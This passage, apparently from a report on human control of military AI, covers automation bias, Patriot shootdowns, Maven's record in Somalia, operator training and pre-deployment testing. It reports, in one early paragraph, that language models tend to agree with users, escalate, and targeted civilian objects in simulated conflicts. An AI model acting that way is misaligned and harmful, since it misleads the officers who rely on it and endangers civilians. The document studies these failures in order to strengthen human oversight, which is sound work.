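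Language models add errors of their own. They can invent facts, and Manson notes that they tend to agree with the person asking and that several studies have found them prone to escalation. An officer who asks why a truck is a launcher may just get a list of reasons, so it is more useful to ask what else the truck could be. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran off-the-shelf models through simulated conflicts and found that every model targeted civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. Those models are now old, so the rates reveal little about current ones, but the wide spread means that a commander can't assume one model will behave like another. *WARBENCH* (2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios drawn from wars since 1945 and found that leading closed models systematically outperformed open ones. An armed force that chooses an open model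 to run on its own computers should not rely on test results from a closed one.

### Relying on the system as far as it deserves

Calibrated reliance means relying on a system only as far as its performance in the current conditions warrants. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook for testers, lists calibrated trust among the things to test during development.

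A detection tool can be worth having even if more than half of its alerts are wrong, as long as a person checks each one. On the road with 20 military vehicles, an alert raises the chance that a vehicle is military from 2% to 28%. That is a poor basis for a strike, but ignoring the alerts would also be a mistake, because they cut the number of vehicles that need a close look from 1,000 to 68. Kraus recounts that US special operators in Somalia found Maven's first software useless and disconnected it. They later found that it could sometimes help, and during one raid an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed.

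He also quotes an officer who described rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Accepting so quickly might be reasonable for a column of tanks on an open plain, where the base rate of real targets is high, but it would be reckless in a farming district.

A commander can check the logs for signs that reviewers rely too heavily on the system. At most 19 of the 68 alerts can be right, so reviewers who confirm 60 of them have confirmed at least 41 civilian vehicles. This check requires an estimate of the system's precision, which the unit can get by having a separate team slowly examine a random sample of alerts.

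### When a warning tool becomes a targeting tool

Suppose engineers build a system to warn convoys about vehicles that may carry rockets. Missing one could kill the crew, while a false alarm causes a short detour, so the engineers set a low threshold. On the same road, the system catches all 20 military vehicles and also flags 196 civilian ones. Its precision is 20 ÷ 216, or 9%, and the convoy commanders are happy with the system.

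An intelligence officer then notices the system's daily list of suspicious vehicles and feeds it into the targeting process. The software hasn't changed, but a false alarm can now lead to a strike that kills a farmer. The analysts who receive the list may not know that it came from a tool for warning convoys, and the convoy commanders' praise will make the tool look well proven.

Raising the threshold would help, but it wouldn't make the tool suitable. The engineers trained it to recognise vehicles that might be dangerous, but a lawful target has to meet a stricter test. Before anyone uses a tool for a new purpose, somebody should measure its error rates for that purpose, and a commander should approve the change as if the tool were new.

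Moving a tool to another place can have the same effect. Manson describes hearing an argument for using weak algorithms at sea in a war with China. The argument was that after commercial ships had time to leave, an algorithm would only need to detect that something was there. Near a fishing port, the same algorithm would still detect boats reliably, but detecting them would be no reason to attack.

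### What the operator and the commander each need to know

The operator has to judge whether she can trust a particular output when she receives it, while the commander has to decide whether the unit should use the system at all in those conditions.

| | Operator | Commander |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | Which objects the system confuses, and how often its alerts are right here | Sensitivity, specificity and the likely base rate in the area |
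| Conditions | How to recognise that a known weak condition has arrived | Which local conditions nobody has tested |
| Data | How old this item is | Who keeps the records current, and whether they do |
| Version | What changed in the latest update | Whether the test results apply to the version in use |
| Purpose | What the alert means and does not mean | Whether testers measured the system for this use |

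An operator can't be expected to work out the base rate from her own screen, because she mostly sees vehicles that the software has already flagged. The commander's staff has to estimate it and tell her. But operators are often the first to notice something in a district that the testers never saw, such as the local practice of carrying pipe on tilted racks.

Commanders should turn what they know about the system into limits that operators can apply under pressure. An operator can act on "no identifications from this detector after sunset" much more easily than on "performance degrades in low illumination." If nobody has tested the system in snow, a cautious commander assumes it fails in snow until a trial shows otherwise.

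An operator needs enough technical understanding to predict the system's mistakes. A unit could test this by showing an operator 20 images, asking where the detector is likely to go wrong, and comparing the answers with the detector's output. Commanders need enough statistics to reject a single accuracy figure and ask where the testers got it, on what mix of vehicles, and with which version of the system. They also need some direct experience. The advance authorisation that Devitt proposes would rest on simulation, exercises, trials and work with the system in theatre. Few senior officers have time for all of that, so they will need specialist advisers, but a commander who can't follow an adviser's answer isn't ready to accept the risk.

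### The dispute over opaque systems

Even a detector's developers usually can't fully explain why it labelled a particular truck a launcher. People disagree about whether anyone can use such a system responsibly.

According to computational reliabilism, a view summarised in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022), people are justified in believing an AI system's results if the process that produces them is correct most of the time. Armies already treat sniffer dogs this way. A handler can't explain how the dog recognises explosives, but knows its record and can tell when it is tired. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) proposes that people act as handlers of opaque AI systems, and calls for a framework of training and use based on trust.

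It also sets out much of the case against opaque systems. People who can't follow how a system reached an output are less able to respond to an error as it develops, and nobody can be completely confident how an opaque system will behave in a particular deployment. Adding explanations may not help, because a model that offers them can be just as opaque in practice. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* adds that opacity makes failures harder to diagnose. After a wrong strike, investigators might be unable to tell the commander whether the system will make the same mistake again.

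Another weakness of reliabilism is that the indicators of reliability are still unclear. A system's record of success is good evidence only for conditions like those in which it succeeded. Peacetime tests resemble war imperfectly, and an enemy will try to widen the difference. Defenders of reliabilism can reply that human judgment is opaque too, since analysts often can't say exactly why a shape looked like a launcher. But investigators can question an analyst, and her colleagues know roughly what kinds of mistakes people make.

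How much an operator must know about how a system works probably depends on whether she can check its output against something else. If a detector labels a truck a launcher and she can see the truck clearly, she can judge the label without knowing how the software produced it. Tested reliability is then enough to justify using the detector to decide where she looks. If a system instead scores a man as a probable fighter from patterns in his phone records, she has nothing comparable to look at, so her approval adds very little and the objection to using an opaque system is much stronger.

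### What the Airwars study found in Somalia

Public evidence on how these limits affect civilians is scarce, partly because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, made one of the few attempts to look for an effect. The study, which the civilian-harm monitor Airwars published with The Intercept on 18 November, covers Somalia, where US special forces received Maven's computer vision in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) sets out the figures:

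| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in deaths came with the rise in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 deaths reflect the higher later rate of 0.52 per strike. The share of strikes with reported casualties also rose, but only about nine of the earlier strikes had any, so that increase could be due to chance.

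The data can't show that Maven caused either increase. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. His administration loosened a rule that had required near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would be unharmed, and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. These changes could fully explain both increases. Some of the later strikes probably didn't involve Maven, since the special operators initially disconnected the software. According to the study, the Pentagon's secrecy makes it nearly impossible to establish AI's role across enough cases.

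For the same reason, the figures can't rule out that Maven prevented some deaths, but they weigh against the claim that it made targeting visibly safer, since harm per strike did not fall. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but Shabibi found no evidence that it reduced harm. Manson's book reports that the first models were less than 30% accurate at detecting objects in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes less than 10%. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because the developers had trained the models on thousands of hours of Somali drone footage.

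Shabibi also describes a 2019 strike near the Syrian village of Barisha, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat, who lost an arm, said that he and the two friends who died were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. Even if he was telling the truth, Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, and an accuracy test would have counted the detection as a success.

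## What training must achieve before operators are held accountable

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. The system classified the first, a British Tornado, as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery's crew had less than ten seconds to decide, and fired in self-defence. The second was a US Navy F/A-18 that was flying nearby when the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist.

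John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, led the team that studied the human role in the shootdowns. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007; MANPRINT is the Army's human-system integration programme), he counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units in that war. Nine were successful engagements of ballistic missiles, and the other two, or 18%, destroyed friendly aircraft. The 18% is a share of Patriot's engagements, not of the friendly aircraft it tracked. With only 11 engagements, the underlying rate could have been much lower or higher.

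The team traced the shootdowns to decisions other people had made years earlier. Designers had automated what they could and left the rest to the crew, without checking whether a crew could handle it. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but training and procedures never covered this. After Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, Patriot units developed a culture of "trusting the system without question". The Army then cut training and assigned less experienced people to the crews.

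Hawley had warned the Army about much of this in an unpublished 1992 paper, so he has some stake in the explanation being right. But the Army's board of inquiry agreed with him about training, concluding that Patriot was too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard". The board's reports are classified, and the public knows them mainly through extracts like that one.

### A crew that changes nothing

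In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley writes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automatic. A simple formula shows why:

chance of a wrong launch = chance that the system misidentifies a track × chance that the crew fails to stop it

If the system misidentifies two tracks in every 100 as missiles, a crew that catches half of these mistakes reduces the wrong launches from two to one. A crew that always agrees with the system prevents none of them, and a poorly trained crew can be worse than no crew if it also blocks some correct launches.

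Requiring a person's consent does not prevent wrong identifications. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in the CSET study *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, report that Patriot was in semi-automatic mode in some of the 2003 incidents, and that a person in the loop confirmed the wrong identification.

### Who was to blame for the F/A-18

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, some commanders wanted a further check before it fired again, so they put the launchers on standby, which prevented them from firing, but left the system in automatic mode. Then electromagnetic interference produced the false missile track. The tactical director, the officer supervising the batteries from battalion level, ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. He meant only that they should prepare, but because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker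 was searching for a ballistic missile when it detected the F/A-18.

The board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the tactical director on the grounds that he had enough evidence to abort the engagement after launch. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted and attributed the board's view to hindsight.

According to Hawley, the director either did not know that his order would cause a launch or forgot in the heat of the moment. If nobody had told him, he was like the man who mistakes a treadmill's button for a light switch. If he forgot, the fair test is whether he had an adequate opportunity to remember. Commanders had improvised the standby arrangement during the war, so he had probably had little practice with it. Either way, he seems less blameworthy than whoever introduced a procedure in which an order to get ready caused a launch and did not rehearse it with the people giving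 the orders.

A member of a badly trained crew can still deserve blame for ignoring plain evidence that an aircraft is friendly. But the Patriot crews acted as the Army had trained them to, and punishing them for that would not have changed the training.

### Similar automation in the Navy

The Navy's Aegis has much the same automatic functions as Patriot, but crews used the two systems differently. The CSET study attributes the difference to doctrine, staffing and training.

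Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default. Two people in a van conducted the engagement, an arrangement the Army later concluded was no longer viable. On an Aegis ship, several qualified officers and sailors work to identify a track, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. A Navy training manual from 1991 warns them that the equipment for checking whether an aircraft is friendly may not be working properly, and recommends getting as many aircraft as possible to the contact.

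The comparison is good evidence that training and procedure change what people do with similar machines, but weaker evidence that the Navy's approach is safer. The crew of the Vincennes shot down an airliner even though Aegis gave them accurate data. The crews' circumstances also differ, because a cruiser has room for a larger team and Patriot often has to deal with ballistic missiles, which leave very little time. The manual dates from three years after the Vincennes shootdown, so the scepticism it teaches may partly be a result of it. It still tells crews to assume that a contact is an enemy if time is short and the correct reply does not come, so a crew that distrusts its equipment can still fire too quickly.

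The Navy spent more than ten years studying its training after the Vincennes incident. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) draws two lessons from that research for Patriot. Operators need practice adapting when a situation does not fit the drill, and ships need to train whole teams as well as individuals.

### What a trained operator can do

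Training must enable operators to predict what the system will do, notice when it is failing and override it under pressure. They also need enough skill at the underlying task to know what to do next.

An operator needs an accurate mental model of the system to predict what it will do. Hawley and his co-authors cite research by Lee and See recommending that operators learn how reliable the automation is, what causes its errors, and how conditions affect both. The aim is for operators to rely on the system as much as its reliability warrants, which is possible only if developers have looked for its weaknesses and are honest about them. Experiments by Wickens and colleagues suggest that people can manage imperfect automation if someone tells them in advance what goes wrong and why.

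To notice that a system has failed, an operator needs evidence other than the system's own conclusion. Rovira and colleagues found that people check the underlying information less carefully when automation gives them a decision. Operators therefore need a habit of checking specific information, such as an aircraft's altitude or the date on a target record. After 2003, the Army began teaching Patriot trainees to query the system's classifications in order to confirm or refute them.

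Overriding an AI system is partly a social skill. An operator may know which button stops a launch and still not press it if her commander has praised speed all week. She needs to have practised holding fire in front of people who would be annoyed by it. Airlines train crews as teams, using a method called crew resource management, to help them use what each member knows. Such training might have helped the officer on the Vincennes who suspected that the aircraft was commercial.

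The controls matter here too. The Army later gave Patriot a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to explicitly consent to each engagement. According to Hawley's essay *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), this setting has the same effect as putting launchers on standby, without the drawbacks.

### Keeping skills that the machine has taken over

Automation makes the underlying skills harder to learn and easier to lose. An analyst who has always worked with yellow boxes drawn on the video may never have learned to find a launcher without them. The psychologist Gary Klein describes how software that filters information for experts also hides from novices the raw information that the experts learned from. New users then become passive and wait for the software to show them where to look.

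A unit could switch the boxes off for part of each week and have analysts search the video themselves. It could also train analysts without the boxes first. Hawley and his co-authors suspect that automation gets in the way of learning, but they leave open whether air-defence operators must begin on a less automated system.

Simulators help, but they can only reproduce failures that somebody has thought of. They may also do little to prepare people for extreme situations, when skilled intervention is most needed.

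How much manual skill an operator needs depends on whether a person could do the job in the time available. An analyst can identify a truck without software, but nobody can guide an interceptor to a ballistic missile by hand, so practising that would be pointless. A Patriot operator is better off practising the judgements that come before launch, such as whether a track behaves like a missile.

### Drills and planted errors

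The Army board criticised Patriot training for emphasising "rote drills" over judgement. Drills work well for teaching a crew to set up a launcher, because the steps always come in the same order, but an air battle has no fixed order. Hawley and his co-authors warn that a trainee could meet the standard for every separate task and still be "clueless" about fighting an air battle. Success in drills also convinces crews and their commanders that the crews are ready for combat.

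The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended training with confusing scenarios and unannounced surprises. In a drill, an instructor might show the analyst who reviews trucks 40 correct nominations and grade her on speed and on following the steps, which teaches her always to confirm. In a session with planted errors, the instructor might include some pipe trucks at dusk and an outdated record, without telling her how many errors there are. Some sessions should contain no errors, or she will learn to reject labels just to be safe.

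The discussion after an exercise matters as much as the exercise. The instructor has to ask what the operator looked at and explain why a decision was good or bad, regardless of how it turned out. Hawley and his co-authors distinguish this deliberate practice, closely supervised by an expert, from letting a crew play through a scenario alone.

Some experimental evidence supports planting errors in training. In the 1993 study of automation complacency, people caught far more failures when the machine's reliability varied than when it stayed constant. But planted errors quickly lose their value, because after about three uses with the same group, trainees recognise a scenario and start trying to beat it. Instructors can also turn a past surprise into a routine drill. A crew that has rehearsed the two shootdowns of 2003 many times may be ready only for those two mistakes.

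This kind of training takes a long time. Hawley and his co-authors collected figures in 2006 for how long people took to qualify in comparable jobs:

| Job | Months to qualify |
|---|---|
| US Patriot officer | about 8 |
| US Patriot enlisted operator | about 9 |
| Israeli Patriot officer | at least 31 |
| US air traffic controller (en route) | 28–40 |

The table shows that the US Army was unusually quick to put people in charge of a missile battery. It does not include error rates, so it cannot show how many extra months would have made US crews safer.

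Longer courses also achieve little if people leave the job soon after finishing them. Hawley's 2011 essay describes a successful demonstration of deliberate practice with soldiers from a Patriot unit. Units could then acquire the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, and its personnel system kept moving operators on before they became proficient. In 2017 he still considered training times too short.

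### Does knowing about AI reduce automation bias?

A general course about AI would be much cheaper than months of supervised practice. The evidence that it would help is weak.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each participant looked at ten pictures of aircraft, for seven or ten seconds each, and judged whether the aircraft belonged to their own side or an adversary. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers also scored each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it.

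People with the least AI background had an estimated 20% chance of changing their answer after advice from the algorithm, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. The researchers think a little knowledge made people overconfident. If they are right, a half-day introduction to AI could make soldiers rely on it more.

However, the advice was right or wrong at random, so changing an answer was sometimes correct. The figures measure reliance on the advice, and only part of that was automation bias. The estimate for the most knowledgeable people is also uncertain, because only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

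In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The comparison used the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
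| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of rounds where it was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected correct AI advice, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to make a mistake by following the algorithm. This is encouraging, but it does not show that education about AI was the reason. AI background did not significantly predict who made the mistake. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of the practice pictures right. The public got 52%, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The adjusted estimates control for practice scores, but five pictures are a crude measure of skill. The two groups also took part three years apart, in 2022 and 2025, and ChatGPT became widely known in between.

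The last row of the table probably exaggerates how often people rejected good advice. The number of rounds is about what one would expect if the researchers counted every easier round with AI advice, including those where the advice matched the participant's first answer. In those rounds, keeping the first answer was not a sign of distrust.

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told the adviser had been extensively tested as when they were told testing was still under way. The public hardly distinguished between the two. An armed force would want its operators to pay attention to test results, provided that the results it gives them are honest.

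Neither experiment randomly assigned people to a course, so neither can show what a course would achieve. The 2025 experiment in which bar charts misled people with AI experience suggests that such experience gives limited protection. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective design measures get people to engage critically with an output and verify it independently. On this evidence, a unit with one week for training should probably spend most of it on the task and on the mistakes its particular system makes.

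### When the software changes

In 2006 the Army tested a Patriot software update meant to fix many of the problems from the Iraq war. Hawley's team watched the test unit prepare. The soldiers completed their training events but did not reach the performance goals, and simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft were still far too frequent in the test. The Army concluded in an evaluation that the update required more of operators than its training standard prepared them for.

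The Army's procedures made this hard to correct. If a test revealed a hardware fault, the programme manager had to produce a plan for fixing it, but the independent evaluator had no authority to demand a similar plan from the commands that trained the soldiers.

Expert users can also misunderstand a system after an update. The CSET study discusses the Boeing 737 Max, on which Boeing had installed new software to help prevent stalls but had not adequately explained it to pilots. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The pilots were qualified, but their understanding of how the aircraft behaved was outdated, and they did not react as Boeing had assumed in its safety analysis.

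A useful rule is to retrain operators only when an update would change what they should expect from the system. For example, an analyst whose classifier gains an "unidentified" label might start to treat every other label as certain. She needs to see examples of the classifier's confident mistakes before her next shift. Someone also has to tell her which of her old precautions are still necessary.

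Frequent updates, like those in Maven's first Middle East trial, make it difficult to keep operators' knowledge current. A commander can hold updates back until operators have practised with them, but this also delays improvements that might prevent a wrong strike. If the commander decides an update can't wait, she can reasonably add checks or reduce the pace for a few days. An operator whose knowledge was correct for last week's version has a good excuse if nobody told her the version had changed.

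### Operators as handlers

*AI, Trust, and Teaming* proposes that operators take part in an AI system's training, as military dog handlers take part in their dogs' training. Handlers learn what confuses the dog during this training, because armies don't expect a soldier and a fully trained dog to work well together at once. Operators would learn about the data, watch the system make mistakes, and try to trick it. After an operation, they would help technicians find out what went wrong and have a say in any retraining.

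In return, the handler would be responsible for what the system does, as a dog handler is for the dog. The handler would also have to stop a strike when using the system seemed too dangerous.

The training part of the proposal is attractive because an analyst who has spent a week trying to fool a detector with pipe and tarpaulins will probably remember its weaknesses better than one who read about them. Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, also expect people to predict a system better as they become familiar with it. But the proposal is a sketch, and the paper reports no trial of it.

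A system like Maven has too many users, more than 50,000, for all of them to take part in training it. A unit could send a few experienced operators to work with the developers and then teach the others, though second-hand familiarity would be weaker. Operators would also need to find out whether their judgements were right. A dog handler sees whether the dog found explosives, but an analyst may never hear whether a truck that the detector flagged as a launcher was one. Her gut feeling about the detector could therefore become confident without becoming accurate.

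The paper acknowledges that the analogy fails in several ways. Copies of one AI system can spread the same mistake across many weapons, and an enemy can poison the data. Soldiers can become too attached to machines; one soldier ran about 50 metres under machine-gun fire to rescue a robot. An update can also change a system's behaviour overnight, while a dog's behaviour rarely changes that quickly.

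The proposed allocation of responsibility is too simple. A dog handler is responsible largely because she decides when to let go of the leash. An AI handler who helped train a system but has four seconds to stop a launch has the knowledge that accountability requires, but not the control. Under the proposal, she could fairly be held accountable for deciding to use the system, if she really made that decision.

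### When training is the wrong remedy

Some problems that look like poor training can come from an interface that hides information the operator needs, or from work that arrives too fast for anyone to check. Training can't fix these problems, and it can make matters worse for the operator, because an organisation that has trained her can say she should have known better. She then becomes a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent. Van Diggelen and colleagues see this danger whenever a person has to decide without enough time or information.

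Patriot's history shows how easily developers can avoid solving a problem by calling it a training issue. Hawley's team reviewed roughly 20 years of assessments and test reports and found that Patriot's developers had often dismissed signs of human error as training issues that the Army could fix later. Most of these issues never received any attention, in training or elsewhere.

Hawley himself became less confident that training was the answer. In 2017 he wrote that he was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for someone supervising a nearly autonomous weapon. He thought it might be unreasonable in many respects to expect people to do that job reliably. It is also unclear whether any crew could have saved the Tornado in under ten seconds. Better training might have helped most before the engagement, by making crews less willing to trust the classification.

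Still, the objection goes too far if it treats training and design as alternatives. Hawley's team found that each improvement to Patriot's controls created a new need for training. An operator who does not understand Weapon Safe may not use it correctly. To find out whether a problem calls for training or redesign, a unit can have its best operators do the task when they are rested and at the pace of real operations. If they also miss the errors, it would be unfair to blame an ordinary operator for missing them, however much training she had.

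### What a training record proves

After a wrong strike, investigators will probably ask early for the operator's training record. It can be important evidence, as it was in the Uber case. If it shows that an analyst learned about the pipe-truck flaw the week before the strike, she can't easily claim she had never heard of it.

But different entries prove different things:

| Entry in the record | What it supports | What it leaves open |
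|---|---|---|
| She attended a briefing on the flaw | She had a chance to learn about it | Whether she understood and remembered it |
| She passed every procedural check | She can work the console | Whether she can tell when the system is wrong |
| She caught 9 of 10 planted errors | She can spot errors of that kind at that pace | How she does when errors are rare or the queue is longer |
| She qualified on last year's version | She understood the system then | Whether she understands it now |

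Even the third entry is less precise than it looks. An operator who catches nine errors out of ten could have a long-run detection rate anywhere from about 56% to almost 100%. Planted errors are also usually more common than real ones, and people tend to miss rare things, so the operator may catch a smaller share of real errors.

No entry shows that she had control on the day. Investigators need the system's logs, the length of the queue and her orders to determine whether she did.

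A complete training record can also be evidence against the organisation. The Patriot crews of 2003 had qualified under the Army's rules, which measured readiness by success in drills. Their certificates were accurate, but they mainly showed that the Army had set a low standard.

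## Questions to ask about operators and their system before deployment

Before deployment, a commander can ask for the same logs, queue lengths and orders that investigators would collect to find out why a strike went wrong. At that point the commander can still add a reviewer, change a screen or decide not to use the system.

### The Pentagon's 2024 guide

In April 2024 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office issued a guide to testing human-system integration in AI systems. It is one of four frameworks that CDAO (2024) announced the following month. The other three cover testing the model alone, the model together with the equipment around it, and the whole system in operational conditions.

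The guide is meant to help test planners decide what to examine about the operators. It groups 13 concepts by the stages of a decision, which helps testers find the stage at which a decision went wrong. Suppose an analyst relies on an old record and confirms a farm truck as a launcher. If the screen did not show the record's date, the analyst needs a new screen. If she saw the date but misunderstood it, she needs a clearer label or better training. If she understood it but had no time to look further, the pace of work needs to be slower.

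The guide is advisory, so a programme manager who ignores it breaks no rule. Nothing appears to have replaced it, but the US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, in force since December 2024, has more authority. The manual assigns responsibilities and sets procedures for the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

In 2025, the US Department of Defense published two guidebooks on testing during development. The February guidebook describes testing in areas such as human-system integration and human-machine teaming as critical to avoiding costly rework. The September one, *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), covers systems that need few or no human operators. A test team today would probably start with the manual to find out what it has to do, and use the 2024 guide for ideas about what to measure in the crew.

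### Australia's checklist

Australia's Responsible AI in Defence Toolkit (2023) has a checklist with eight headings, which Devitt reproduces. Under the first seven, developers explain what the AI does, how they built it, what its inputs and outputs are, whom or what it acts on, where the military will use it, and how it fits into the wider system of control. Under the last, human-machine interaction, they explain how the AI interacts with its operators across the whole range of human involvement.

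*A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Devitt, Gan and colleagues, 2020), a forerunner of the toolkit, reported on a workshop in Canberra that brought together 104 people from 45 organisations. The workshop's organisers produced a checklist, a matrix for recording ethical risks and their remedies, and a template for a formal assurance plan that contractors on larger, riskier programmes would write. The report is not an official position of the Australian military.

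The Australian checklist's question about operators is much easier to answer than the American guide's concepts are to test. A developer could truthfully write that an analyst confirms every nomination, but that doesn't show whether she can spot a bad one. However, the checklist considers the operator alongside the people the system may harm, because the same form has to describe both. It seems most useful early in design, before there is anything to test.

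The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2025) requires a named "Accountable Officer" for each AI capability at each stage of its life. This officer must document and accept the system's risks and limitations, explain them before handing responsibility to the next officer, and make sure that users' training matches the risk. The policy does not specify what evidence would show that the training worked.

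### The list of questions

Tradewind AI's *Responsible AI Toolkit*, an online questionnaire for US defence projects, asks for a full list of the situations in which a system will have to work, and asks about the load on its users. *Accountability*, a page in an Australian government framework for civilian AI, asks whether anyone assesses operators' knowledge and how operators keep up with changes to the system. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Young and colleagues, 2021) makes recommendations on handovers between machine and human, and on retraining when developers revise a model.

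In *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI*, Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024) summarise an expert session at a summit in Seoul. They point out that many military systems rely on a human to correct the machine's errors, and that testers seldom check whether the human does.

The table below lists 12 questions based on these sources. The last column gives each question's source, and "inferred" means that the question follows from the evidence on interfaces, time, limits and training. The stopping results are all inferred. Each means that the unit should not deploy the system until someone has fixed the problem and repeated the test.

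| Area | Question | Evidence | Result that should stop deployment | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interface | Do operators know what each item on the screen means? | A knowledge test at the console | Several operators misread something that bears on a strike | The 2024 guide |
| Interface | Can they check an output against evidence the system did not produce? | Observed checks of right and wrong outputs | They have nothing else to look at | Devitt |
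| Tempo | Can the crew properly check everything that arrives in the busiest hour? | Timed checks and a forecast of the peak | The peak exceeds what the crew can check | Inferred |
| Tempo | How does the workload affect their accuracy? | Error rates and workload scores at both paces | Errors rise sharply at a pace the unit expects to meet | Tradewind AI |
| Limits | Which expected conditions has nobody tested? | A list of local conditions beside the test record | A likely condition is untested and no order excludes it | Tradewind AI |
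| Limits | Can operators predict the system's mistakes? | A prediction test | They do no better than someone who assumes it is always right | Inferred |
| Training | Has each operator shown the necessary skill? | Sessions with planted errors | The record shows only attendance | *Accountability* |
| Training | Does their training match the current version? | Version numbers in training and test records | An update changed what they should expect, and nobody retrained them | Horvitz and colleagues |
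| Task division | Does the crew catch the errors it is there to catch? | Results for the software alone and with a crew | The plan counts the crew as a safeguard, but it stops few errors | Helmer and colleagues |
| Task division | Can a person take over when the system hands a task back? | Rehearsed handovers, with timings | Taking over needs more time than the system gives | Horvitz and colleagues |
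| Authority to refuse | What happens if the operator refuses or does nothing? | An exercise in which refusing is right and unwelcome | Silence counts as approval, or crews give in to pressure | Inferred |
| Authority to refuse | At which points do operators feel unable to use their own judgment? | Interviews, compared with logs | They must answer for a decision they could not change | Devitt |

The question about independent evidence adapts an item from a workplace-safety scorecard that Devitt applies to the military. That item is the risk that an organisation has no offline way to check its AI's predictions. Devitt's example is a targeting system that turns intelligence into recommended orders, which staff cannot verify before they pass them on. She also looked at Palantir's 2023 marketing demonstration of its language-model platform for defence. It had an option labelled "validation", but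 she found no public explanation of how an operator would validate anything.

### Measuring what operators know and do

Knowledge tests are easy enough to give to everyone. They work best at the console with real examples, because an analyst who can recite what a score means may still treat 0.9 as near certainty when it appears beside a truck on the screen.

In a prediction test, operators say what the system will output for each image. If the detector is right on 90% of the images, an operator who can identify the vehicles herself and assumes the detector is always right will predict 90% of its outputs without knowing anything about its weaknesses. Testers should therefore choose a set of images on which the detector is wrong about half the time, so that this operator would score only about 50%.

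The best-known test of situational awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). Testers freeze a simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask the operator, for example, where a truck is, what it is doing and where it will be in two minutes. They compare the answers with the simulator's record. Devitt argues that operators also need to know which parts of the task the AI is doing and how well, so testers should ask about that too.

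Freezing interrupts the work, and operators who expect a freeze may start memorising the screen. It can also penalise a sensible operator who doesn't memorise a figure she can look up at a glance. The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) instead leaves the screens on and measures how quickly the operator finds the answer.

Testers often measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index, on which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. A score of 60 out of 100 has no fixed meaning, but it is informative if the same crew rated their workload at 40 when the pace was slower.

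The most important measure is how often operators accept the system's outputs when it is right and when it is wrong. To measure this, testers need to know the correct answer for each item. They should also compare acceptance rates across conditions. Suppose a detector is right 90% of the time at noon and 40% at dusk. If operators accept 85% of its outputs at both times, their reliance is not calibrated, even if they can all explain that the detector is less accurate at dusk.

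These counts also show whether the people and the software work well together. If the system is right with probability *r*, operators correct a share *c* of its errors, and they wrongly overrule a share *w* of its correct outputs, then:

share of correct final decisions = *r* + (1 − *r*) × *c* − *r* × *w*

In an example from Helmer and colleagues, an AI system that is 95% reliable but hard for people to correct may do worse in practice than a 90% reliable system that works well with its users. Suppose operators overrule 2% of each system's correct outputs, but correct 10% of the first system's errors and 70% of the second's. The first then reaches 95 + 0.5 − 1.9 = 93.6% and the second reaches 90 + 7 − 1.8 = 95.2%, so a buyer who compared only the software would choose the system that does worse in use.

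### Why surveys are not enough

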